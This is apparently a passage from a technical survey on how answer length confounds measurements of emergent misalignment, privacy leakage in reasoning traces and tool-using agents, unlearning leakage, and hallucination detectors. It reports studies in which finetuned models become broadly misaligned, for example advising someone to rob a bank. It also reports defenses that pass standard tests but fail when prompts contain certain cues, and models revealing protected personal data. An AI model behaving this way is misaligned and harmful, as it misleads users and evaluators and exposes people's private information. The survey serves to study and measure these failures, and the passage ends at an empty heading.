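Developers can mix benign examples into the narrow training data, which researchers call interleaving, instead of repairing a model afterwards. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, adding between 1% and 50% benign data (counted by examples, not tokens) to bad examples about code, law, medicine and security. Randomly chosen benign examples reduced emergent misalignment only moderately and made the model's answers less coherent, especially when many were added.

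Selecting the benign examples worked better. Kaczér and colleagues scored each one by how much harder its answer was to predict for misaligned models than for an aligned one:

score = (misaligned loss − aligned loss) ÷ (aligned loss + *ε*),

where each loss is an average over the answer's tokens and *ε* is a small constant that guards against an artifact of length. A short answer can have a very low aligned loss by chance, and dividing by it would produce a huge score.

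Suppose a short answer has an aligned loss of 0.05 and a misaligned loss of 0.20, while a long one has 1.0 and 1.6. Without *ε*, the short answer scores 3.0 and the long one 0.6. With an illustrative *ε* of 0.5, the short answer scores 0.27 and the long one 0.40, so the long answer ranks higher.

Many of the top-ranked examples were refusals, which made the trained models less coherent, so Kaczér and colleagues filtered them out. This gave the best overall results of the methods they tested. Other researchers disagree about whether interleaving prevents emergent misalignment at all.

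### The length of the test questions

*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (ICML 2026) attributes much of this disagreement to the standard test, which uses short questions. In experiments on the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5, no single property of the benign data explained the conflicting results, but lengthening the questions substantially changed the measured misalignment of both models. A defense that looks effective on short questions may therefore look different on long ones.

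The length in question here is the prompt's, not the output's. A longer prompt may lead to a longer answer, but it may also resemble the training prompts more closely or give the model more context to respond to. Adding irrelevant text to some questions and relevant details to others would help distinguish these explanations.

The study also identified a region of the model's activations that predicts whether a set of benign data will make interleaving effective. Rewriting benign data to fall within that region substantially reduced misalignment in both models. The sensitivity to prompt length therefore doesn't justify dismissing all defenses, but it is a reason to test them on more varied questions. Domingues and colleagues add that some defenses leave models that pass standard tests but become misaligned when a prompt contains certain cues.

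The same caution applies to *An Emergent Mirage*, which relied on the eight standard questions. Equalizing the lengths of the training answers doesn't show whether the repair would have held on longer prompts.

### Benign controls

The best evidence that emergent misalignment is real comes from experiments that train a second model on good answers to similar prompts. If finetuning or the subject matter caused the misalignment, the second model should become misaligned too.

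Domingues and colleagues did this on the largest scale. They finetuned eight open models on 13 datasets, 12 of which had a control with the same prompts but aligned answers. Instead of the eight questions, they used 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and discrimination, and left out items from the same field as the training data. They measured the change in each behavior as

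(rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before),

so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The average change was close to zero for the controls. For the models trained on bad data it ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B.

Some of Ministral's change may reflect damage to its abilities, since its average score on three capability tests fell by 6.7 points. Qwen's result may be due to its unusual architecture, because the adapters left a large part of the network untouched. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one training run.

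The eight standard questions tracked the overall size of these changes reasonably well (rank correlation 0.84) but missed some completely. Models finetuned on insecure code averaged a misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions, although their discrimination score rose by 0.18.

OpenAI likewise found that training on incorrect answers in many fields caused emergent misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, got a less clear-cut result with chemistry answers that people had written on a question-and-answer site. The most upvoted and most downvoted answers to the same questions both caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted ones caused more.

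Unusual but harmless data can have a small effect too. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences and, separately, on toilet-themed answers. Among coherent answers, 5.9% and 4.5% respectively were misaligned. A rate of around 5% is therefore weak evidence that bad training content has generalized. Schreiber and Goldstein cite two rates from the original study. The 20% on the selected questions is well above this level, but the 6% on the 48 questions fixed in advance is not.

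### Overtraining

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment often results from training for too long. They used models trained on secure code as controls and counted a model as misaligned only if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its control. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but it appeared with both seeds in only two of the 12 open models, each of which had more than 200 billion parameters. This may help explain why insecure code had so little effect on answers to the eight standard questions in Domingues and colleagues' experiments, where the largest model had 70 billion parameters.

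Misalignment also appeared late. At the last checkpoint before it became significant, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding task. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early would have avoided misalignment and preserved at least 90% of the task skill.

Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, by contrast, misaligned all 12 models, and stopping the training early never prevented this while keeping 90% of the task skill. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference to overlap between the medical data and their test prompts, which also cover harm and safety. Overtraining therefore can't account for every case, and the financial advice in *An Emergent Mirage* may behave more like the medical data than like code.

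Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found that misalignment usually rose as the training loss fell. Changing the learning-rate schedule did not make the model clearly better aligned elsewhere when it had learned the bad financial advice equally well. Soligo et al. (2026) offer a possible reason in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. General misalignment reaches a lower loss than misalignment confined to one field, and is more stable when the model's parameters are disturbed.

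If the amount of training matters this much, the number of examples is a poor measure of how quickly a repair works. Reporting the number of tokens and the training loss as well would make repairs with long and short answers easier to compare.

### The judge's criteria

Absolute misalignment rates depend heavily on the judge. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and slightly different rules for scores exactly on the threshold, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also criticize a common judge prompt for opening with a worry that the model might be harmful, which could influence the scores. Rao and colleagues used this wording.

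In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (2026), Hao and Andrews examined answers that the standard judge had marked as misaligned. Some came from models that had merely carried over the style of their training data, for example by answering a serious question with a database query or rambling fiction. A revised judge prompt that described the training data and excluded such cases lowered the measured rates of misalignment. Hao and Andrews don't think this invalidates emergent misalignment, but the result shows how a style learned in finetuning, of which answer length is one feature, can affect the score.

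Comparisons within a single study can be more stable than the absolute rates. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) varied the alignment threshold from 20 to 40 in steps of five. At every threshold, a later phase of training reduced misalignment in more than 96% of the 75 matched runs. However, changing the threshold can't remove a length bias in the scores themselves.

The benign controls described above match the subject or the prompts, but not necessarily the lengths of the answers. A length difference probably doesn't explain why a model advises someone to rob a bank, but it could change the size of a measured effect. Where good and bad answers to the same prompts already exist, researchers could measure that change by retraining both models on pairs of equal length.

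## Leakage rates measured by sampling

A leakage rate is the share of sampled outputs that contain something the model should not reveal or express. The misalignment rates in the studies above are one kind. Others measure how often answers give away a patient's diagnosis or a fact that developers trained the model to forget. Researchers mark each output only as leaking or not, so an output with ten leaks counts the same as an output with one.

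### Rates per output and rates per token

Suppose one model leaks in 20% of its outputs, which are 200 tokens long, and another leaks in 36% of its outputs, which are 400 tokens long. The difference in length can account for the second model's higher rate. Each of its outputs consists of two 200-token stretches, and if each stretch has a 20% chance of containing a leak, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8² = 36%. Under the constant-chance formula introduced at the start, both models have the same chance of leaking per token, about 0.11%.

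Someone choosing a model to deploy still needs the rate per output, because users receive whole outputs and the second model will leak in more of them. A researcher asking whether a training method made a model more careless also needs to know how much the extra length contributed to that rate.

Leakage rates per token make a wordy model look safer if its leaks always come in the first sentence. They also mislead when a refusal ends the output. Suppose two models each refuse 80% of requests and answer the other 20% with 500 tokens that contain one leak. The first model's refusals are 20 tokens long and the second's are 200. Their outputs average 116 and 260 tokens, which gives 1.7 and 0.8 leaks per 1,000 tokens. The second model looks about twice as safe only because its refusals are longer.

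Researchers can avoid most of this problem by recording where each output first leaks and comparing the share of outputs that have leaked by token 50, 100 or 200. In the first example, if 20% of the second model's outputs have leaked by token 200, its extra leaks come from the second half of its outputs. If 36% have already leaked by then, the extra length isn't responsible. Because stopping early is one way to avoid leaking, outputs that end before the cutoff should stay in the total.

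### Forcing models to reason for longer

*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) changed the length of a model's reasoning directly. The model played a personal assistant with access to a user's profile of 26 fields, such as age, address and health conditions. It had a task, such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment, and someone asked it for one of the fields. Sharing the user's age is appropriate with a doctor but not with a restaurant. The model was instructed to use placeholders instead of personal data in its reasoning.

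GPT-4o-mini extracted the personal data from both the reasoning and the answer. The reasoning counted as leaking if it contained at least one private field. Answers had two scores, one for how often the model shared data when it should and one for how often it withheld data when it should.

The length experiment used three open models from early 2025: R1-Qwen-14B, QwQ-32B and R1-Llama-70B. Without intervention, they reasoned for about 350 tokens on average. Green and colleagues set budgets of 0, 175, 350, 700 and 1,050 tokens and ran 640 prompts with three random seeds. If a model tried to stop before reaching its budget, they replaced its end-of-reasoning marker with "Wait," "But, wait," or "Oh, wait". When it reached the budget, they inserted a sentence saying it had finished thinking, and it then had to answer.

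As reasoning length increased from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the share of reasoning traces with private data rose by 12.35 percentage points on average, and the share of answers that revealed nothing inappropriate rose by 9.85 points. The models also shared data less often when they should have, by 7.8 points for R1-Qwen-14B and 3.5 for R1-Llama-70B, while QwQ-32B changed little. Longer reasoning therefore made the answers more cautious in general but did not help the models distinguish what they should share from what they should not.

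Some increase in reasoning leaks is expected because of how the score works: a trace that extends a shorter one can only add private fields. But the increase was far smaller than a constant chance of leaking per token would produce. On the full benchmark, without a forced budget, about 54% of these models' traces contained private data. If that was also the rate at 350 tokens, the formula gives 32% at 175 tokens and 90% at 1,050, a rise of 58 points compared with the measured 12.

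Most leaks therefore probably happen early, or only on certain prompts. An examination of 100 leaking traces supports this. In about three quarters of them, the model simply recalled the one detail in question. For example, a model asked for the user's age tends to write it down, which needs fewer than 1,000 tokens.

The experiment lengthened the reasoning but not the answers, so the change in the answers needs a different explanation. Green and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "But, wait" lead a model to reconsider its decision to share. The budget clearly caused the change, because the researchers set it, but a larger budget brought both more tokens and more of these phrases. The smallest nonzero budget also cut many traces off at half their usual length. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences made the answers more cautious.

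Another experiment changed the content of the reasoning while keeping its length nearly the same. After a model finished reasoning, the researchers replaced all personal data in the trace with placeholders and let the model write its answer. On average, the eight models avoided inappropriate sharing 3.1 points more often, but shared appropriate data 8.1 points less often. The content of the reasoning can therefore affect the answer without a change in length. The placeholders may also have reminded the models to be careful. Three models, QwQ-32B, s1-32B and DeepSeek-R1, gave answers that were no more private with the placeholders than without them.

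### Leaks in the reasoning and leaks in the answer

A leak in the reasoning matters because some interfaces display the reasoning, and Green and colleagues found that models accidentally continued their reasoning in 5.6% of answers. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, November 2026) measured the two kinds of leak separately on newer models. Each model had three synthetic personal records in its instructions and a rule never to give one person's data to another. It then received 630 direct and indirect requests for protected data. The table shows the share of completed replies that leaked with reasoning switched on.

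| Model | In the answer | Only in the reasoning | In either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 79% | 7% | 87% |
| Apertus 70B | 51% | 20% | 73% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 27% | 50% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 75% | 13% | 89% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 0% | 49% | 50% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 3% | 3% |

Olmo 3.1 32B would rate as highly as the Gemma models on its answers alone, but half of its full replies, reasoning included, contained protected data. Turning reasoning on lowered the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that leaked from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies had a leak in either the reasoning or the answer. Apertus 8B's answers leaked more often with reasoning (79%) than without (69%), so longer reasoning doesn't always lead to more cautious answers.

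The output limits were also different, at 600 tokens without reasoning and 8,192 with it. Excluding unfinished replies matters little for the models in the table, since the 8,192-token limit cut off at most 9% of their reasoning traces. But it cut off 47% of the traces from an early training version of Apertus 8B, mostly because the model was repeating itself, so that version's 88% exposure rate covers only about half of its replies.

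Leaks are also harder to mark in reasoning than in answers. Two AI judges agreed with the study's automatic check on about 95% of answers, but on only 85% and 74% of reasoning traces. Part of the disagreement came from mentions the check deliberately excluded, such as a diagnosis the user had already named. A comparison between reasoning and answers can therefore depend on the marking rule as well as length.

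Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, studied secrets that a model has to infer. An assistant received information from several tools, such as a calendar and a bank statement, and no single tool's output revealed the secret. An answer counted as a leak if it stated a sensitive conclusion that followed from combining the outputs and that the task didn't require. Four models did the same 1,000 tasks with reasoning off and on. Turning reasoning on lowered the share of leaking answers from 89.4% to 81.4%, while the models still completed 98% of the tasks.

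With reasoning on, 71.4% of the 4,000 outputs leaked in both the reasoning and the answer, 11.0% only in the reasoning, and 10.1% only in the answer. Overall, 92.4% leaked, slightly more than the 89.4% of answers that leaked with reasoning off. As with Qwen3 8B, the answers leaked less often with reasoning on, but the complete outputs did not.

Leakage also rose with the number of tool results a task required. In tests of six models without reasoning, it was 78.7% for tasks that needed two results and 93.4% for tasks that needed five. More results give the model more clues to combine, but they probably also lead to longer answers. Comparing answers of equal length across these tasks would show whether length accounts for some of the rise.

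Very short answers can leak too. Otroshi Shahreza asked models yes-or-no questions about other people's records. Without reasoning, both Apertus models answered 93% of the questions about diagnoses correctly. An ordinary check would miss these leaks because a one-word answer doesn't contain the diagnosis. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) list length among the features of harmless-looking outputs that can vary with a secret in the prompt and so carry information about it. They did not study whether equalizing lengths would prevent this.

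### Separating length from what the model reasons about

Switching reasoning on changes both how much a model writes and what it writes about. When deciding whether it can share a record, a model may look up the record, compare names and check the rule, and each step can lead it to repeat private data. Otroshi Shahreza saw this with questions that required working out an answer from a record, such as an age difference. With reasoning on, the Gemma models almost stopped answering these questions, but their reasoning still repeated the relevant data more than 60% of the time.

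Leakage rates can vary with the subject of a request, even when the request has nothing to do with anyone's data. Olmo 3 7B repeated protected records in 8% of replies to a question about opening hours and 32% of replies to a question about a form's deadline. The deadline question may have made the model look through its instructions more closely, or it may have led to longer reasoning. The rates alone are not enough to tell which.

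A better experiment would fix the number of reasoning tokens and vary what the model does with them. One group of traces could continue with prompts to reconsider, as in the budget experiment, and another with prompts to restate the task or plan the answer's wording. If both groups gave equally cautious answers, the extra tokens would be enough to explain the caution. If only the first group became more cautious, reconsideration would explain the change.

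Researchers could also take one long trace, cut it after 175, 350 and 700 tokens, and have the model answer from each point. This would show when the answer changes and whether the change follows a particular step in the reasoning. Because all three versions come from the same trace, differences between separately sampled traces would not affect the comparison.

### The worst of several samples

The share of leaking outputs also depends on how researchers sample. Many tests use greedy decoding, in which the model chooses the most probable next token at each step and normally gives the same answer each time it receives a prompt. Otroshi Shahreza used this setting, so the reported rates measure the share of requests that cause a leak, not how often the same request would cause one if repeated.

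Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, found that greedy decoding can hide a great deal in models trained to forget something, a procedure called unlearning. Their measure, leak@k, samples *k* answers to the same question and takes the highest leakage score:

leak@k = expected value of max(*S*₁, …, *S*ₖ),

where each score *S* runs from 0 to 1. If answers either leak or don't, leak@k is the chance that at least one of the *k* answers leaks.

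A simple estimate takes *k* samples and records the worst. To reduce noise, Reisizadeh and colleagues draw a larger number *n* and average over every possible set of *k*. If *c* of the *n* answers leak, the estimate is

If *c* of a model's *n* sampled answers leak, the probability that at least one of *k* answers drawn at random from those *n*, without replacement, leaks is 1 − (number of ways to choose *k* answers from the *n* − *c* safe ones) ÷ (number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*). The fraction is the probability that all *k* answers are safe.

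If two of ten sampled answers leak, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* = 3 answers leaks is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Around 200 samples per question reportedly give stable results.

For a single question with a fixed chance *p* of a leak, leak@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. This has the same form as the formula for tokens but rests on a safer assumption, because separate samples are independent once the prompt and model are fixed. The formula still fails if researchers set *p* to an average over many questions. If half the questions never cause a leak and the other half do so 40% of the time, the average of 20% predicts an 89% chance of a leak in ten samples. The true figure is about 50%, since half of the questions never cause a leak.

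More samples and longer samples detect different kinds of leaks. Ten outputs of 100 tokens contain as much text as one output of 1,000, but each new output starts again from the prompt. In an example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, the first sensitive token was unlikely, but once the model had sampled it, the rest of the secret became very likely. If a leak depends on how the answer begins, ten short outputs give it about ten times as many chances to occur as one long output. But if a model reveals a secret only after several paragraphs, 100-token outputs could miss it no matter how many are sampled.

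Leak@k rose sharply with *k* for almost all the unlearning methods tested, though their ranking mostly stayed the same. The exception to this rise was the paper's own method, which repeatedly samples the model during training and adds the most revealing answers to the material it should forget. On TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictional authors, this method kept leakage close to zero even with 128 samples.

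Two models sampled *k* times each can still produce different amounts of text. If one unlearning method leaves a model writing 30 tokens per answer and another leaves it writing 300, the second model has more room to mention the secret in every sample. Reporting leak@k for both the first 30 tokens and the full answers would show how much the extra text contributes to the measured leakage.

A large *k* also makes lucky guesses more likely. One test question asked which new bus route would replace route 666, and the answer was 669. A model retrained without the source text gave unrelated text under greedy decoding, but at least one of its 64 sampled answers contained the right number. Researchers therefore need to compare an unlearned model with one that never saw the information, using the same number of samples and similar output lengths.

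### Traits outside their training context

Leakage rates can also measure how often a trait learned in finetuning appears where it shouldn't. Inoculation prompting is a training technique meant to prevent this. Developers add a request for the unwanted trait to the finetuning prompts, such as an instruction to write insecure code, and leave it out when they use the model. They hope the model learns to show the trait only when asked. To test this, researchers sample answers without the instruction and compare how often the trait appears with how often it appears in an ordinarily finetuned model's answers.

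These two models may write answers of different lengths. Finetuning teaches a model the style of its training answers, including their length. If inoculation ties that style to the instruction, the inoculated model may return to its original length when the instruction is absent, while the ordinary model keeps the length it learned. If the training answers are short, the inoculated model would then write more and have more chances to show the trait, so the comparison would understate the benefit of inoculation. Long training answers would make the comparison exaggerate that benefit.

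How much output length affects the measured leakage rate depends on the trait. An answer in the wrong language is usually recognizable from the first word, so extra tokens change the rate little. Flattery or dangerous advice can appear anywhere in a response, so its rate is more likely to rise with length. No one appears to have tested whether length explains any of the measured benefit of inoculation prompting.

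For traits that are easy to locate in a text, researchers could check this with existing answers by counting how many show the trait within the first 100 tokens. Traits that an AI judge scores from the whole answer, such as misalignment, are harder to check this way because the judge may score a truncated answer as incoherent. Sampling new answers with a request for a fixed length would avoid the truncation, but the request changes the prompt and could affect how often the trait appears.

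## Length as a baseline for hallucination detectors

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Most hallucination detectors estimate how uncertain the model was when it wrote an answer. Their scores often vary with the answer's length, and so do the labels from some of the automatic graders that researchers use to test the detectors. When both vary with length, a detector can look accurate because its scores separate long answers from short ones.

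### How researchers test a detector

In a typical test, a model answers questions with known answers. The detector gives each answer an uncertainty score, and a grader compares the answer with a reference and labels it right or wrong. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one.

One common score is perplexity, which is high when the answer's tokens were improbable on average. Another is sequence probability, the probability of the whole answer, which tends to be lower for longer answers. Semantic entropy takes several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning, and measures how widely they spread across the groups.

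A length-only baseline uses the number of tokens in an answer as the uncertainty score. It ignores the answer's content, so a detector that can't beat it may not be measuring anything other than length.

### Graders that count shared words

Many tests have used a grader called ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. Precision *P* is the share of the answer's words in that series, and recall *R* is the share of the reference's words. The score is

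F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*),

and an answer below a threshold, often 0.3, counts as a hallucination.

Suppose the reference answer is "Canberra". The one-word answer "Canberra" scores 1. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/6, so it scores 0.29 and counts as a hallucination.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how much this grader affects the results. Two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered about 11,600 questions from the standard datasets NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. The paper graded each answer twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, which checked it against the references. The table shows each detector's AUROC averaged over the datasets. The last three detectors use the model's internal activations.

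| Detector | Llama: ROUGE-L | Llama: AI judge | Mistral: ROUGE-L | Mistral: AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |

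With the AI judge, all six detectors scored lower on Mistral's answers, but three scored higher on Llama's. The largest drop was for perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper's abstract gives this drop as 45.9%, which is the difference divided by the lower score. As a share of the original score, it is 31%.

Length bias can't account for all of these changes, because ROUGE-L also rejects correct answers that use different words from the reference. But the paper found that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the threshold, whether or not they were right. In a further test, the sentences in Mistral's answers were repeated, which added no information. After four repetitions, the AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

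Three people also labeled 200 of Mistral's answers, which the researchers had selected to include many disagreements between the AI judge and ROUGE-L. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the AI judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.72 and ROUGE-L's was 0.14. Both figures would probably be higher on a random sample.

### How a shared bias produces a high score

Suppose half of a model's answers are long and half are short, and the two groups are equally accurate. A biased grader marks 60% of the long answers and 20% of the short ones as wrong, whether or not they are correct.

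| | Long answers | Short answers | Share that are long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked wrong | 30% of all answers | 10% | 75% |
| Marked right | 20% | 40% | 33% |

When length is the detector, its AUROC is the chance that a random answer marked wrong is longer than a random answer marked right, with ties counted as half. The chance that only the answer marked wrong is long is 0.75 × 0.67 = 50%, and the chance that both have the same length is 0.75 × 0.33 + 0.25 × 0.67 = 42%. The AUROC is therefore 0.50 + 0.21 = 0.71, although length is unrelated to truth here. A perfect detector of false answers would score only 0.50, because this grader's labels are also unrelated to truth.

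*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) analyzes mathematically how a grader's errors affect comparisons between detectors. If the errors are unrelated to the detectors' scores, they add noise and may move every AUROC towards 0.5, but they don't favor any detector. If both the errors and the scores vary with length, some detectors will look better than they are and others worse.

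They then tested eight types of detector with seven types of grader, using four models and four datasets. To check the graders, four people labeled each of 450 answers. The table shows how well five of the graders agreed with these people, on the same scale as above, and how strongly the graders' verdicts correlated with token count. A negative correlation means longer answers tended to get worse grades.

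| Grader | Agreement with people | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.0 |
| AlignScore | 0.82 to 0.87 | −0.1 |
| ROUGE-L, recall only | 0.71 to 0.75 | 0.0 |
| ROUGE-L, F1 above 0.3 | 0.20 to 0.21 | −0.6 |
| BERTScore | 0.13 to 0.16 | −0.7 |

The AI judge and AlignScore, a model trained to check whether one text supports another, had little or no length bias and agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. An AI judge used this way checks an answer against a reference instead of choosing the answer it prefers, which leaves less room for the length preferences described earlier. The recall-only version of ROUGE-L doesn't penalize extra words, but a model could exploit it by listing several guesses.

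Length-only baselines did about as well as real detectors when the grader measured word overlap or similarity, but ranked last when the grader was an AI judge. A grader's bias can also pass into a detector through training. Scores from a classifier trained on ROUGE-L labels correlated with length at −0.7, while scores from a classifier trained on an AI judge's labels showed no correlation with length.

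Length can still be informative when the grader is better. *The Illusion of Progress* also tested length-only baselines with its AI judge, after showing the models five example answers to each type of question.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread in length of several answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |
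| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

For each model, the best length measure beat Eigenscore but not semantic entropy. The best measure for Llama was the worst for Mistral, so choosing a measure in advance might give worse results. The contrast with Santilli and colleagues' results suggests that the link between length and error depends on the models, prompts and questions, even when the grader is good.

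### Comparing detectors with token count

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared token count with 46 detectors. The study needed answers that people had already checked for hallucinations and models whose token probabilities were available, which limited it to three open models from 2023. The table shows AUROCs averaged over these models.

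| Task | Token count | Best detector |
|---|---|---|
| Answers based on a supplied text (RAGTruth) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Short factual answers | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Long factual answers | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Questions about things that don't exist | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The tasks define errors differently, which may explain much of the variation in how well length predicts hallucination. In RAGTruth, an answer counts as a hallucination if it has at least one unsupported passage, so longer answers have more chances to fail. For questions about things that don't exist, the only correct response is to say so, which usually takes few words. When the task asks for long factual answers, each answer gets credit for up to 32 supported claims, so a short answer can fail by leaving too much out, which may cancel the extra risk of error in longer ones.

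Wang and Li (2026) found a stronger link with length in *HalluCXR*, a test of six models that interpret chest X-rays. Each model described 856 images, answered a yes-or-no question about each one and suggested possible diagnoses. A keyword search compared the findings in each response with those in the radiologist's report, and counted any invented or missing finding as a hallucination. A statistical model that predicted hallucinations from response length alone reached an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's stated confidence, the type of question and the complexity of the case raised the AUROC only to 0.858.

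Wang and Li also report an AUROC of 0.782 for length across all responses. A statistical model with length as its only input should rank responses in the same order as length itself, so the 0.843 presumably comes from a different set of responses, perhaps those that included a usable confidence figure.

Much of length's predictive power came from differences between types of question. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 187 characters on yes-or-no questions and hallucinated in 21% of its responses. When asked for possible diagnoses, it averaged 1,834 characters and hallucinated in 97%. Within a single type of question, length had an AUROC of 0.789 for diagnoses, 0.645 for descriptions and 0.449 for yes-or-no questions.

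Even the 0.789 may mostly reflect differences between models. One of the six models, BiomedCLIP, selects findings from a list instead of writing text, and its responses to the diagnosis question averaged 128 characters. The other five models each averaged at least 1,399. BiomedCLIP hallucinated in 79% of these responses and the others in 96% to 99%, so BiomedCLIP produced about two thirds of the responses without hallucinations. A detector that only distinguished BiomedCLIP from the other models would score about 0.77.

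### Comparing answers of similar length

Agnimo and colleagues tested whether detectors still worked among answers of similar length. They sorted each model's RAGTruth answers into five equal groups by length. For Llama 2 13B, the share with hallucinations rose from 27% in the shortest group to 85% in the longest. Within groups, token count's average score as a detector was only 0.54 to 0.57, as we would expect when lengths differ little.

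The detectors' results depended on the model. On Mistral's answers, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.76 overall and between 0.64 and 0.75 within the five groups, which suggests that length alone doesn't explain its score. On both Llama models, the same detector fell to around chance or below. A detector based on the model's attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens, improved from 0.50 to 0.77 across the groups for Llama 2 13B but showed no such trend for Mistral. RAGTruth mixes summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of data, so the groups may also differ in the kind of task.

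The clearest example of a detector that kept its advantage at every length is the Latent Critic, from Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026). It checks an AI agent's tool calls (the structured commands the agent uses to book a flight, for instance) for details that the user never gave, such as an invented travel date. The detector is a small add-on to the agent's model that reads the model's internal activations. The table compares it with a separate AI judge of similar size, trained on the same examples.

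| Length of tool call (characters) | Share with hallucinations | Latent Critic | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–89 | 45% | 0.966 | 0.894 |
| 90–127 | 61% | 0.965 | 0.926 |
| 128–173 | 58% | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| 174 or more | 70% | 0.955 | 0.903 |

The Latent Critic led in every group, although its lead in the third was smaller than the sampling error. Among the longest tenth of calls, it scored 0.865 and the judge 0.803, but that comparison has only 31 cases. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh don't report a length-only baseline. The shares in the table imply that ranking calls by length group alone would give an AUROC of about 0.59, so length can't explain scores above 0.95.

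*The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) tests a detector that measures how strongly a model favors one option for the first token of its answer. Because the detector works before the answer has any length, it might seem immune to length confounding. Across three small models and two datasets, it averaged 0.820, slightly above the 0.793 of a method that compares the meanings of ten further answers.

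First-token confidence still correlated weakly with answer length (between −0.11 and −0.25) because wrong answers tended to be both longer and less confident. Controlling for correctness reduced the correlation almost to zero on the PopQA dataset, but on the other dataset, TriviaQA, two of the models still had correlations of −0.18 and −0.17. An AI judge labeled the answers as correct or incorrect, so any length bias in its verdicts would affect this control too.

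### Length as a real sign of error

The main objection to treating length as a nuisance is that wrong answers may really be longer. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests this could happen because a model adds context to make a false answer coherent, or because an early mistake leads to further ones. Hard questions could also produce answers that are longer and more often wrong. In any of these cases, length can help someone decide which answers to check.

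To test whether length predicts errors, researchers need a grader that extra words can't influence. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) used exact-match grading, which marks an answer correct only if its final number or option letter matches the reference. A correct final answer gets the same grade after 50 tokens of working as after 5,000, so grader bias toward short answers can't produce a link between length and error.

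Althoubi tested eight configurations of Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Gemma 3 models, running two of the Qwen3 models both with and without reasoning. Each configuration answered each of 1,171 problems eight times. As a hallucination detector, length alone had AUROCs of 0.757 to 0.965 on mathematics problems with open-ended answers and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. On MATH-500, the largest set of mathematics problems, the configurations with reasoning averaged 0.872 and those without it averaged 0.878, so the link between length and hallucination isn't specific to reasoning models.

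Althoubi notes that the results for length on the Gemma models are still inflated. Multiple-choice responses that don't clearly select an option count as wrong, and these responses tend to be longer.

The output limit creates a similar problem on the AIME mathematics competition. Olmo 3 7B reached the limit of 32,768 tokens in 11% of its attempts, and 9% of its attempts contained no answer. Attempts without an answer made up almost a third of those marked wrong. The limit may therefore explain some of length's success on AIME, even though the grading is exact. On MATH-500, fewer than 1% of attempts reached the limit.

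Exact matching also doesn't show why length predicts errors. Length may mainly indicate which problems are hard. If so, it would help little in choosing between answers to the same problem. Althoubi's data include eight attempts at each problem, so comparing the lengths of right and wrong attempts within each problem would test this.

### Scores that rise or fall without length

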